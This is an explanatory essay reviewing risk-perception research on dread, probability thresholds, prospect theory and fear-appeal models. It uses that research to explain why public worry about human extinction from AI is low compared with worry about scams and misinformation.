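Slovic's team replied to part of the objection. If nearly everyone dreads nuclear power, their levels of dread may vary too little to explain why some think it riskier than others do, even if dread makes them all think it risky. To get around this, another research group recruited 367 people likely to disagree about nuclear power, including environmental campaigners, car-wash attendants and nuclear engineers. Among them, many of the relationships that earlier studies had found between hazards also held between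 people. So the model can explain some individual differences, at least for a divisive technology, but it explained few for most of the 30 hazards.

Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, raised a different problem, that dreading something is not the same as judging it risky. They reanalysed a larger survey by Slovic's team, in which 175 people had rated 90 hazards and estimated how many people each would kill in an average year. Using 84 of the hazards, they tried to predict the ratings of dread and of risk from the same features, including expected deaths and benefits. They measured effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.38 for expected deaths means that a hazard one standard deviation higher in expected deaths is rated 0.38 standard deviations higher, other features being equal.

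Expected deaths had an effect of 0.38 on perceived risk, second only to the threat to future generations. Their effect on dread was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. The potential for catastrophe went with more dread but not with higher perceived risk. If that is right, the public does consider the number of deaths when judging risk, though that number has little or no effect on dread. This broadly fits an earlier finding by Slovic's team, who reported in *Rating the Risks* that they could predict lay risk ratings almost perfectly from dread, lethality and people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years.

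The finding about dread depends on how the data are coded. When Gregory and Mendelsohn replaced the raw number of deaths with three broad classes and simplified the other scales, the effect of expected deaths on dread rose to 0.23 and became statistically significant, and the effect of expected deaths on perceived risk rose to 0.62. The raw numbers may have hidden part of the relationship, because a few hazards kill far more people than the rest and can dominate this kind of analysis. It is safer to conclude that expected deaths predict dread weakly and perceived risk well.

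The dread factor may also have little to do with dread in the everyday sense. In *Judging dread*, Griffiths (2015) gave 1,838 people from 28 countries questionnaires about hazards in either emotional or neutral wording. The emotional wording was mainly associated with differences in ratings of personal control and voluntary choice. Ratings of severity, which made up the larger part of the dread factor, hardly differed. Griffiths concluded that the factor is mostly an unemotional measure of how bad the outcome would be. If so, the public would look more reasonable, but a hazard could score very high on "dread" without frightening anyone.

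Even the two-factor map may be too simple. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, from vaccination to AI. One factor resembling dread had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The second explained only slightly more of the ratings than the third, fourth or fifth, and it didn't clearly match the unknown. The classic finding about dread has therefore held up much better than the one about the unknown.

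### Why AI can score high without frightening people

Studies that apply this approach to AI have mostly looked at its uses and effects in general. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that people's overall view of AI's value was more strongly related to its perceived benefits than to its perceived risks (0.71 against −0.50, again in standard deviations). It found no such relationship with how likely people thought the developments were. That fits the idea that people react more to what a technology would do to them than to how likely it is, though an overall view of AI isn't the same as a fear of it.

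Extinction from AI ought to score near the extreme on almost every scale. Nobody outside a few companies chooses the risk, personal skill can't protect against it, it would kill everyone, and scientists disagree about how it would happen. If dread decided which risks people fear, extinction should be the AI danger that worries them most. In Ipsos's October poll, though, fewer people saw a high risk of extinction than of any other harm listed. Some respondents may have taken "high risk" to mean "likely", which would partly explain the low ranking. But Travis M. asked about worry instead in *What's scaring people about AI?*, and the three highest-ranked of 16 issues were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

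The availability heuristic depends on examples that come to mind, and the affect heuristic depends on feelings people already have. People have met scams and misinformation, or know someone who has. For nuclear power, they can picture a mushroom cloud, and Slovic and colleagues mention a suggestion that its resemblance to nuclear war fuels the argument over reactors. Extinction from AI has no victims to remember and no agreed picture of what it would look like, apart from film scenes that many viewers consider fantasy, so it brings few examples to mind and stirs little existing feeling.

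This is compatible with very high ratings on the scales, because a rating doesn't require an image. Someone who has never thought about superintelligence can still work out, when a researcher asks, that it would be new and that she couldn't control it. Slovic and colleagues describe a survey on hazardous industrial sites in which nobody answering open questions mentioned future generations, although threats to future generations had mattered a good deal in studies that supplied a scale for them. The same effect may explain why more Britons pick AI from a list of possible causes of extinction than name it unprompted.

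Hussain and colleagues found some evidence that what comes to mind matters separately from the scales. They used data from a project in which people respond to a cue word with the first words they think of. The nine scales alone predicted 82% of the variation in average risk ratings, and adding these word associations raised that to 91%. The researchers didn't test whether hazards with fewer or vaguer associations worry people less, and the explanation for AI depends on that. The explanation does fit with a point in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), that people have to see AI as a threat before they fear it, but can see it as a threat without fearing it.

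AI's novelty may even make it seem less dangerous. In the 2013 study, hazards that scored higher on dread got higher risk ratings, while those that scored higher on unknown risk got lower ones, by about the same amount. For a hazard high on both, the two effects would roughly cancel out. This evidence is limited, since the study covered 30 hazards, none of them much like AI, and League members in the 1970s had rated nuclear power the riskiest of all even though it was extreme on both factors.

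An accident could reverse the effect of novelty. For each of 30 hazards, Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students to imagine an accident that killed one or two people and to rate how far it would serve as a warning of worse to come. The students rated accidents as stronger warnings when the hazard was less familiar (a correlation of 0.71) or more dreaded (0.58), and the two factors together predicted the ratings closely (0.92). If people react to real accidents as those students expected, an AI accident that killed very few people could do more than years of argument to make extinction seem possible.

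## The view that people ignore risks they judge too unlikely

If it would take an accident to make extinction from AI seem possible, many people presumably see it as impossible now, or nearly so. The second explanation for the mismatch between worry and expected deaths is that people ignore risks they consider this unlikely. In the 1970s the economist Howard Kunreuther, working with Slovic and others, proposed that people treat a risk as zero until its judged probability passes some threshold. Below the threshold, the size of the disaster makes no difference, even if it would kill everyone.

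People have a sensible reason to ignore unlikely risks. Kunreuther and Slovic (1977) point out in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* that people have limited time, energy and attention, and so only a "finite reservoir of concern". Anyone who worried about every one-in-a-million danger would have little time for anything else. On this view, ignoring unlikely dangers would be a good habit that becomes a mistake when the danger is big enough.

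### Insurance against unlikely losses

The best-known evidence for a threshold comes from laboratory experiments on insurance. Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. According to Theil's *To Insure or not to Insure?*, participants imagined six urns, each holding 1,000 red and blue balls. They lost points if they drew a blue ball, unless they had bought insurance for 1 point, and they aimed to finish with as few negative points as possible. Urns with fewer blue balls carried larger losses, so the expected loss was always 1 point, the same as the premium.

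The table shows the urn experiment alongside a version that Theil ran in Vienna in about 2000, in which every loss was a hundred times larger and in money rather than points.

| Chance of loss | Loss in 1977 (points) | Loss in Theil's version (money) | Share who insured in Theil's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 60% |
| 1 in 200 | 200 | 20,000 | 59% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 57% |
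| 1 in 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 42% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 4 | 4 | 400 | 28% |

Economists would not have expected the 1977 result. In the standard theory, people multiply the utility of each possible outcome (how good or bad it is for them) by its probability, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. The theory usually also assumes that people are risk-averse, so losing 1,000 points hurts more than 1,000 times as much as losing 1. Such people would buy insurance at this price for every urn and value it most for the urn with the 1,000-point loss.

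The 1977 team discussed two explanations. One was a threshold: participants rounded 1 in 1,000 down to zero but took 1 in 4 seriously. The other was that each further point lost hurts less than the one before. If the pain grows with the square root of the loss, losing 100 points is only ten times as bad as paying the 1-point premium, so a 1% chance of losing 100 is a tenth as bad as paying it. A 25% chance of losing 4 points is half as bad. Someone who feels this way would object to insurance least when the loss is small and likely, but would still never buy it at this price. A threshold explains the purchases more easily, as long as people are risk-averse about the chances they do notice.

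Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker used money instead of points in 1980 and found the opposite preference. So did Henri Loubergé and Jean-François Outreville in 1994, but only when they shuffled the questions and asked them one at a time. When they listed the questions in order, as the 1977 team had, about half of the participants insured against each loss. Theil also listed his questions in order, but he stated the chances as losses per thousand instead of using coloured balls. Twice as many of his 118 students insured against the least likely loss as against the most likely. He concluded that the 1977 preference was an artefact of the urns and points.

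That may be too strong. Theil compared three designs that different teams had used in different countries over more than twenty years, so more than the format varied. He also left out an experiment with real pay, a five-hour computer game that Kunreuther and Slovic describe. Participants ran a farm and bought insurance against natural hazards. Their earnings in the game set their wages, and they too preferred to insure against the likelier, smaller losses. Even in Vienna, 40% of the students turned down fairly priced insurance against a loss of 100,000, which risk aversion can't explain. Some people do seem to ignore a chance of 1 in 1,000, but the urn experiments don't show what people in general do.

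Kunreuther and Slovic got more practical evidence from homeowners. Few Americans in flood-prone areas had bought insurance voluntarily, even when the government heavily subsidised it. Their team interviewed 2,055 homeowners in such areas and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California. A surprisingly large number of the uninsured expected no federal aid at all, although economists might suspect that they were counting on the government to rescue them. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) reports that most seemed never to have considered how they would recover from a disaster. When asked about their decisions, people in both the survey and the laboratory said they were not inclined to worry about unlikely hazards.

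The interviews suggest other reasons for not insuring. Many homeowners didn't know they could buy a policy, or were wrong about its terms, and someone who has never heard of flood insurance hasn't decided that a flood is too unlikely to insure against. Others thought of insurance as an investment and felt they had wasted the premium if they never made a claim. That attitude would lead people to prefer insuring against likely losses even if they had no threshold below which they ignored risks.

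Ignoring risks below some threshold can be reasonable. In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) assume that people make the best choice they can but have to spend time or money to find out how likely a rare event is. Suppose a homeowner guesses that a flood has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $100,000 of damage. Her expected loss is $100 a year. If finding out the true risk and comparing policies would take a weekend that she values at $300, she may reasonably not bother. She would change her mind if the possible loss were larger or the information quicker to get. On this account, the threshold depends on the situation, and insurers and regulators can lower it by making the facts quicker or cheaper to obtain.

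### Prospect theory and the overweighting of small chances

Kahneman and Tversky reached almost the opposite conclusion about small probabilities. According to their prospect theory, published in 1979 and revised in 1992, people choose as if an unlikely outcome were more likely than it is. In the revised version, a weight *w*(*p*) takes the place of the probability *p*:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*g* / (*p*^*g* + (1 − *p*)^*g*)^(1/*g*)

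The number *g* measures how much people distort probabilities. If *g* is 1, the formula leaves *p* unchanged, and lower values mean stronger distortion. Tversky and Kahneman estimated *g* at 0.69 for losses.

A 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of 0.01^0.69 / (0.01^0.69 + 0.99^0.69)^(1/0.69) = 0.0417 / 1.0508, or about 0.040. People therefore treat it roughly as they would treat a 4% chance if they weighed probabilities accurately. A 5% chance gets a weight of 11%. People overweight probabilities up to a little above one in three and underweight higher ones, giving an even chance, for example, a weight of 45%.

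*Probabilistic Insurance* (Wakker, Thaler and Tversky, 1997) reports surveys about a policy with a 1% chance of not paying out when the customer makes a claim. People wanted more than 20% off the premium to accept it. They would lose out only if they suffered the loss and the policy also failed. If the loss has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. A person who ignored very unlikely risks should ignore that one too, and so should not need such a large discount.

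The formula also implies that people will value eliminating a risk more than reducing a larger one by the same amount. Going from 10% to zero removes 17 percentage points of weight, while going from 20% to 10% removes about 9. Slovic and colleagues asked college students about a vaccine against a disease expected to strike 20% of the population. Some read that it protected half of those who took it. Others read that the disease had two equally common strains and that the vaccine gave complete protection against one and none against the other. Under both descriptions the vaccine cut a person's risk from 20% to 10%, but 57% of students said they would take it when given the second description and only 40% when given the first. The second description let students think of one strain that the vaccine would eliminate.

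Overweighting a probability is different from overestimating it, and people do both. Slovic and colleagues told participants how many Americans died each year in motor accidents, then asked them to estimate the deaths from other causes. Participants tended to guess too high for rare causes and too low for common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease did, though disease killed about 15 times as many. They were also overconfident. When they gave odds of 10,000 to 1 that they had picked the more common of two causes of death, they were wrong about 10% of the time. A threshold applies to the probability a person has in mind, so a homeowner could ignore a serious danger because she is wrongly confident that it is unlikely.

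It would be unwise to apply the formula to the tiniest risks, because the value of *g* comes from choices about far larger probabilities. *Rediscovering Risk*, a discussion of this research, warns that near zero and one "all bets are off". The formula would give the 1 in 8 million annual extinction hazard from the earlier table a weight of about 1 in 58,000, or 138 times its actual probability, and would imply that people exaggerate the least likely disasters the most. Kahneman and Tversky, however, had suggested in 1979 that people either ignore highly unlikely events or give them too much weight.

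### A divided response

*Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) reports an experiment in which some people ignored an unlikely loss and others bid far more than the expected loss to insure against it. Participants bid real money for insurance against losing $4, with the chance of loss ranging from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where the expected loss was 4 cents. At that level, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents. The researchers then raised the loss to $40, and a similar split lasted through 50 rounds.

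The two theories may therefore describe different people, and an average can hide this. If six people in ten gave a 1% chance no weight and the other four weighted it at 10%, the average would be 4%, as the formula predicts, even though nobody weighted it at 4%.

Fifty rounds give people plenty of practice at bidding but little experience of the loss. If the chance of a loss is 1% a round, there is about a 60% chance that none will occur in fifty rounds. So the experiment doesn't show that the split would survive if people clearly understood how often the loss occurs.

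The split also appears when the stakes are large. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an insurance experiment with large sums and very small probabilities, in which many people would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Some participants knew the exact probability and others had only a vague idea of it. When the probability was vague, fewer people refused to pay anything, and those who would pay offered more. If extinction from AI works the same way, experts' disagreement about its probability may make the public more worried.

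### Reading the odds and living with them

How much weight people give an unlikely risk also depends on how they learn about it. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read the odds of two gambles with people who had to learn them by pressing buttons and seeing the outcomes. Those who read the odds gave rare outcomes too much weight, as prospect theory predicts, while those who pressed buttons gave them too little. Slovic and Weber (2002), in *Perception of Risk Posed by Extreme Events*, had found the same contrast in earlier research and give part of the reason. In a small number of tries, a rare event often occurs less frequently than its probability suggests. If an event has a 1% chance of occurring on each of 15 tries, 86% of people will never see it. The other 14% will see it far more than 1% of the time, and Slovic and Weber would expect them to overweight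 it.

This helps to explain why the same person might choose to pay to avoid a 1% risk described in a questionnaire but do nothing about a similar risk at home. A homeowner beside a river has usually had many years without a flood, so a leaflet about a one-in-a-hundred-year flood may not worry her.

Drivers get even more of this misleading practice, since even bad drivers get home safely nearly every time and may take this as proof of their skill. Fewer than one in five American motorists wore seat belts in the early 1980s, despite advertising campaigns and warning buzzers. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) argued in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage* that the danger on any one trip was too small to concern people. Each trip had about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of killing a person and a 1 in 100,000 chance of disabling them.

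Over 50 years, or about 40,000 trips, the same figures give a 1% chance of death and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury. In the laboratory, people who considered the lifetime risk were more favourable to seat belts than those who considered a single trip. Slovic and colleagues also cite later studies suggesting that television and radio messages about the lifetime risk can get more drivers to wear seat belts. Kunreuther and Slovic recommend presenting flood risk over a longer period too, since a 1% annual chance of a flood becomes a 22% chance over 25 years.

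The two descriptions are equally accurate, so someone who worries about a 33% lifetime risk but not about the trips that make it up is inconsistent, as one would expect if she ignores risks below a threshold. The threshold would then depend partly on the period she has in mind. It isn't clear how long the change of mind lasts, though. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) still called that an open question more than forty years after the seat-belt paper.

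Extinction is an extreme case of this problem, because nobody can learn how likely it is from experience. A person can read that researchers put the chance at 10%, and the experiments suggest that people give a described probability of that size at least its due weight. But she may use a chatbot every day for years without anything terrible happening. That experience is almost no evidence of what a far more capable system would do, yet it could reassure her as safe trips reassure a driver.

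### When feeling drowns out probability

People who ignore risks below some threshold treat all those small probabilities as zero. Strong feeling can instead make people overreact to unlikely risks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it "probability neglect" when people focus on how awful an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is. They may then demand protection against a one-in-a-million danger about as urgently as against one a hundred times likelier. Sunstein's idea goes further than prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities but still respond to changes in them.

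In 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The typical answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. The odds mattered much less when the outcome was something the students could feel. To avoid a short, painful electric shock, they would typically pay $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%, an increase of less than half.

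Slovic and Weber think people overweight rare disasters partly because a description of a terrible event sets off an emotional reaction that they fail to scale down for its low probability. This may also explain why insurance bids split into two groups, with the high bids coming from people who pictured the loss. However, the loss was only $4, so probably few people dreaded it.

If extinction from AI brings few images to mind, as argued in the last section, most people should be sensitive to its probability, as people were with the less emotional outcomes in Rottenstreich and Hsee's comparison. They would then care a good deal whether the chance is Hubinger's 10% or LeCun's 0.01%. A vivid accident could lead to probability neglect, leaving them equally alarmed by either figure.

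### How likely extinction would have to be

If people neglect extinction because they think it too unlikely, they should give it a very low probability when asked. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (earlier titled *Beliefs about the end of humanity*), using five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. They asked about extinction from any cause, with AI as only one of the examples.

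The median American estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 5%, both in 2022 and in 2024. The median Chinese estimate was 15%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, with only 143 participants in China. In each of these surveys, about three-quarters of people put the chance at 1% or more. About two-thirds said extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, and 92% of the Americans surveyed in 2022 thought humanity could do something to make it at least slightly less likely.

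The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. The median answer was 30% among Americans and 40% among Chinese participants. Most people therefore required a higher probability than they had estimated.

| Group | Median chance required for top priority | Share requiring more than their own estimate |
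|---|---|---|
| US, 2022 | 30% | 71% |
| China, 2023 | 40% | 64% |
| US, first experiment: control group | 20% | 75% |
| US, first experiment: asked about a city first | 9.5% | 63% |
| US, second experiment: control group | 22% | 61% |
| US, second experiment: trained in expected value | 20% | 77% |

These thresholds are very high. The American participants' median estimate implies about 400 million expected deaths from extinction this century. Yet when another group of Americans ranked eight issues for society to prioritise, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

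Kunreuther and Slovic's threshold is the point below which a person treats a risk as zero. The 30% is not a threshold in that sense, because these participants did not treat the risk of extinction as zero, even though they did not rank it first. They thought the world should spend 11% of its income on preventing extinction (the median answer), compared with the 2% they believed it was already spending.

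Some of the answers also contradict one another. In the 2022 American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority. But 71% of the same sample said the probability of extinction would have to be higher than their own estimate before it should take that priority. At least a third must therefore have taken both positions. They may have agreed with the statement because it sounds responsible and mentions no competing issue. Or they may have had no particular probability in mind until a researcher asked for one.

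The two experiments make the second possibility more likely. In the first, researchers began by asking half of 1,000 Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. They hoped the question would make people see how much worse extinction would be. Someone who required 20% for the city and considered only expected deaths would require just 0.0025% for extinction, because the world has 8,000 times as many people. The question lowered the median requirement for extinction only from 20% to 9.5%. When participants divided limited resources between extinction and five current problems, those who had considered the city gave extinction almost the same priority as everyone else.

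In the second experiment, the researchers taught people to multiply probability by harm, in a lesson of 10 to 15 minutes with examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption. Most people learned the method, with 85% getting at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to apply it to extinction. Their priorities didn't change, and neither did the probability of extinction they required before putting it first. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group, so the lesson left more people thinking extinction was too unlikely to come first.

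If people ranked extinction by comparing its probability with a threshold, lowering the threshold should have led at least some of them to rank it higher. Coleman and colleagues think priorities may be fairly fixed, though they can't rule out that beliefs about probability play some part. People may simply care more about those suffering now than about a disaster that may never come, but the studies didn't examine that closely.

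The 5% figure also calls for some caution, because people's estimates depend heavily on the scale they are given. Coleman and colleagues asked for a percentage between 0 and 100, a scale on which 5% already looks small. When Spencer Greenberg surveyed Americans about extinction within 50 years, over 30% put the chance below one in ten million. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes another survey in which the lowest answer was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible could have chosen the lowest answer in each of the three surveys, and researchers would have recorded very different probabilities.

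A sizeable minority may thus treat the chance of extinction as zero, as some bidders did with a 1% chance of loss. But a threshold can't easily explain the rest. Insurance bids split only at 1%, the lowest chance that McClelland and colleagues tried, and the typical American estimate of the chance of extinction is 5%. Prospect theory doesn't explain their responses either, since it predicts that people give a 5% chance more weight than it deserves. Most participants judged extinction possible, bad and preventable, but still ranked it behind healthcare and schools. Their views about who could prevent it may help explain this. When asked to rate how far different groups could meaningfully reduce the risk, on a scale from 1 to 7, Americans gave governments an average of 5.8 and typical individual citizens 3.0.

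## The view that people act only when they think it will help

Someone who thinks ordinary citizens can do little to prevent extinction, as many Americans seem to, has no obvious reason to act, however frightened they are. The third explanation is that people need two beliefs before they act on a danger: self-efficacy, the belief that they can carry out an action, and response efficacy, the belief that the action would reduce the danger. A heavy smoker may lack only the first, because he is certain that quitting would protect him but also that he couldn't last a week without a cigarette.

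Much of the theory comes from research on fear appeals, which are messages that try to change people's behaviour by describing a threat. Psychologists wanted to know why these messages sometimes work and sometimes fail.

### Judging the threat and judging the remedy

The American psychologist Ronald Rogers published protection motivation theory in 1975. In its first version, people's motivation to protect themselves depended on how bad they thought the harm would be, how likely it was, and how well the recommended precaution worked. Rogers multiplied the three, so a person who was sure that a precaution was useless would have no motivation to take it, even against a terrible and likely harm.

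In 1983 he added self-efficacy and sorted the beliefs into two appraisals. When people appraise a threat, they weigh how severe the harm would be and how vulnerable they are to it against whatever they gain by carrying on as before. When they appraise their means of coping, they weigh whether the precaution works and whether they could manage it against its drawbacks. A smoker appraising the threat would think about how bad lung cancer is, his own chance of getting it and how much he enjoys smoking. When appraising his means of coping, he would think about whether giving up lowers that chance, whether he could do it and how miserable the first few weeks would be.

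Researchers test such a theory by writing messages that change one belief at a time. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, gave 153 undergraduate smokers invented essays that differed in four ways: how likely and how serious they made the illnesses sound, how much they said quitting would help, and how much control they suggested smokers had over the habit. The same method can show how people combine their beliefs, which matters to anyone trying to get frightened people to act.

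### Adding and multiplying

Suppose two people rate, out of 10, how threatened they feel and how much they think they can do about it. One is terrified and feels helpless, while the other is moderately worried and thinks she can do something.

| | Terrified and helpless | Worried and able |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 9 | 5 |
| Efficacy | 1 | 6 |
| Motivation if the scores add | 10 | 11 |
| Motivation if the scores multiply | 9 | 30 |

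If the scores add, the two people are about equally likely to act, and frightening either one a little more would add the same amount to their motivation. If the scores multiply, the worried person is more than three times as motivated as the terrified one. Raising the terrified person's threat score from 9 to 10 would then add only 1 to her motivation, while raising her efficacy score from 1 to 2 would add 9. A campaigner who thought the scores multiply would therefore explain what she could do instead of describing the danger further.

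Rogers (1985), in *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals*, tested the two rules on 89 undergraduates. He described a hypothetical danger, varied how harmful it was, how likely it was and how well a precaution worked, and asked whether the students intended to take the precaution. Their answers fitted addition well but fitted multiplication, his original rule, badly.

A student who doubted that a weak precaution would help could still say that she intended to take it, because the danger was imaginary and she would never have to follow through. The result is therefore better evidence about willingness than about action. Rating scales also have no natural zero. If both scales started one point lower, the terrified person's scores would change from 9 and 1 to 8 and 0, and their product would imply that she had no motivation.

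### When fear gets in the way

Under either rule, more fear never reduces the motivation to act, but the communication researcher Kim Witte thought it could. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), she proposed the extended parallel process model, which builds on an earlier distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it.

According to the model, people who hear about a danger first judge the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant to them, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become frightened and consider whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they try to control the danger, for example by buying sunscreen after reading about skin cancer. Otherwise they try to control their fear, for example by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that somebody is trying to manipulate them. The more serious the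 threat seems, the stronger either response will be.

In *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, Witte (1995) uses the term "critical point" for the level of threat at which people switch from controlling the danger to controlling their fear. She estimates it by subtracting the threat score from the efficacy score. The worried person in the example above gets 6 − 5 = 1, which predicts that she will act, while the terrified one gets 1 − 9 = −8, which predicts that she will look away. Frightening the terrified person further would make matters worse, and even the worried one would stop acting if her threat score rose from 5 to 7 and her efficacy score stayed the same.

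In a pilot study, Witte had 40 students read a message about preventing AIDS. Students whose sense of efficacy exceeded their sense of threat had more favourable attitudes to condoms than the others, but the two groups' intentions to use condoms did not differ significantly. The others were more inclined to avoid thinking about AIDS and to feel manipulated by the message. Witte calls these results preliminary.

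Her calculation also can't show whether the group as a whole has given up, though it can identify the people in it who feel most helpless. She converted both scores to a common scale by comparing each student with the rest of the sample, which makes the average difference between efficacy and threat zero in any group. Roughly half the students were therefore bound to fall on each side of zero, and the split was 20 to 19. Avoidance is hard to measure too, since, as Witte notes, people who are avoiding a subject may not know it.

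The response to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer, shows that efficacy isn't enough by itself. In 1988 the American authorities urged some 80 million households to test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but most people didn't respond. According to Witte, they didn't feel threatened, because they underestimated how serious radon was and believed the levels in their own homes were below average. People who thought their own home probably had a serious problem were more inclined to test.

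Nuclear power poses the opposite problem, because people feel threatened but have little idea what they could do. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, European authorities tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. In a poll cited by Witte of people living near two French nuclear sites, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened.

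Witte suggests that people living next to a reactor might control their fear by denying that an accident could happen, ignoring the reactor or protesting angrily. Protest seems out of place on that list, because a resident can't make a reactor safe by taking precautions at home, but she and her neighbours might get it closed. Where only joint action can reduce a danger, protest may be the most practical way to reduce it.

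### The smoker and the person who fears AI

A smoker who quits gets most of the benefit himself, whatever other smokers do. Someone worried about human extinction from AI can stop using chatbots, move to the countryside or store tinned food, but none of these would save her from it. She can only try to change what companies and governments do, by signing petitions, donating, protesting or voting.

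Smokers and people worried about AI are also likely to have different doubts. Most smokers know that quitting would help but doubt that they can do it. A person worried about AI can easily sign a petition, but may doubt that her signature will make any difference. Teaching her how to write to her representative would address a doubt she probably doesn't have.

PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* describes much the same problem from a campaigner's point of view. People who accept the danger can feel as though they have received a cancer diagnosis and can do nothing about it. Others deny the risk or keep it apart from the rest of their lives, as Witte's model predicts. PauseAI recommends writing letters, protesting, donating and joining a group, and assures readers that these are not hard and have a real impact. Readers can check for themselves that writing a letter is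 easy, but they have only PauseAI's word that it has an impact, which is the claim they are more likely to doubt.

### Believing that a group can succeed

A person can think her own signature is nearly worthless and still believe that a million signatures would change the law. Psychologists call this belief in what people can achieve together "collective efficacy" or "group efficacy". It is one of three motives in the best-known psychological model of protest. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears tested that model in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (2008) by combining 182 results from earlier research.

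Another motive is a sense of injustice, which depends on comparisons as well as on hardship. A study from the 1940s found that American military policemen, who waited a long time for promotion, were more satisfied than airmen who rose quickly. The researchers concluded that the policemen weren't comparing themselves with the airmen. Anger about unfair treatment predicts protest better than merely noticing the unfairness does. Here anger helps people to confront whoever is responsible, which is rather different from Witte's view of angry protesters.

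The remaining motive is social identity, the feeling of belonging to a group. Identifying with a movement matters more than identifying with the wider group it represents, so a woman who thinks of herself as a feminist is more likely to protest for women's rights than one who identifies only with women in general. Van Zomeren and colleagues put identity at the centre of their model. In the model, identity directly encourages people to act, and also makes them more likely to feel an injustice to the group as their own and to believe that the group can correct it.

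In *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model*, Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) later combined results from 123,707 people and added moral conviction as a fourth motive. Their online supplement, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, separates measures of what people did from other measures, such as what they intended to do.

| Motive | Correlation with intentions | Correlation with behaviour |
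|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Injustice | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Group efficacy | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Group efficacy accounts for about 16% of the variation in intentions but only 6% in behaviour. Most of the studies were surveys, so some of the relationship may exist because people become more hopeful after they join a successful campaign. People who believe that a group will succeed may also decide that it doesn't need them, a problem that is part of the argument about reasonable choice.

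The model helps explain why opponents of data centres have found so many supporters. Van Zomeren and colleagues distinguish lasting disadvantages, such as discrimination, from specific grievances, such as a new tax or a plant planned nearby. A sense of injustice and a belief that acting would help predicted action better for specific grievances. One likely reason is that these grievances are easier to put right, and people who oppose a plant can see what winning would involve.

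Extinction from AI fits the model less well. It would kill everyone, so no group would come off worse than another, though people may think it unjust that a few companies impose the risk on everybody else. People also have no obvious group to identify with, because nearly everyone belongs to humanity but few people organise on its behalf. Workers with a shared employer or profession have found it easier to act on other concerns about AI. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an article by Social Change Lab in Waging Nonviolence, cites the 2023 strikes by Hollywood writers and actors, which were partly over AI, and protests by Google's staff that led the company to withdraw from a military AI project. These workers already had colleagues to organise with and employers who needed their work.

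Coleman and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well. Americans apparently saw little role for themselves in reducing the danger, though few believed it was beyond anyone's control. Their greater confidence in governments could give them a reason to put pressure on politicians, but also an excuse to leave the matter to them.

### How a sense of control can reduce worry

People who feel in control of a danger often worry about it less, so campaigns that increase efficacy may also reduce worry. In the psychometric studies, lack of control was one of the ratings most closely correlated with dread. People who don't feel threatened have little reason to use whatever control they have.

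In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein described a related tendency, now called unrealistic optimism. He asked 258 students to compare their own chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than others to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Any one student could have been right, but students can't on average have better chances than their classmates. They were especially optimistic about bad events they thought people could control.

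A smoker who believes he could stop whenever he liked has high self-efficacy, but that belief may make him feel safe enough to carry on. The same belief could lead another smoker to quit at once if something had already frightened him. Whether a sense of control leads to action or complacency therefore depends partly on whether people still feel threatened once they have it.

Surveys can miss the connection between worry and action for a similar reason. Suppose fear makes some smokers quit. A year later, they have good reason to worry less than those who kept smoking. A researcher who surveyed both groups then would find that the quitters were less worried, and might wrongly conclude that fear had discouraged people from quitting.

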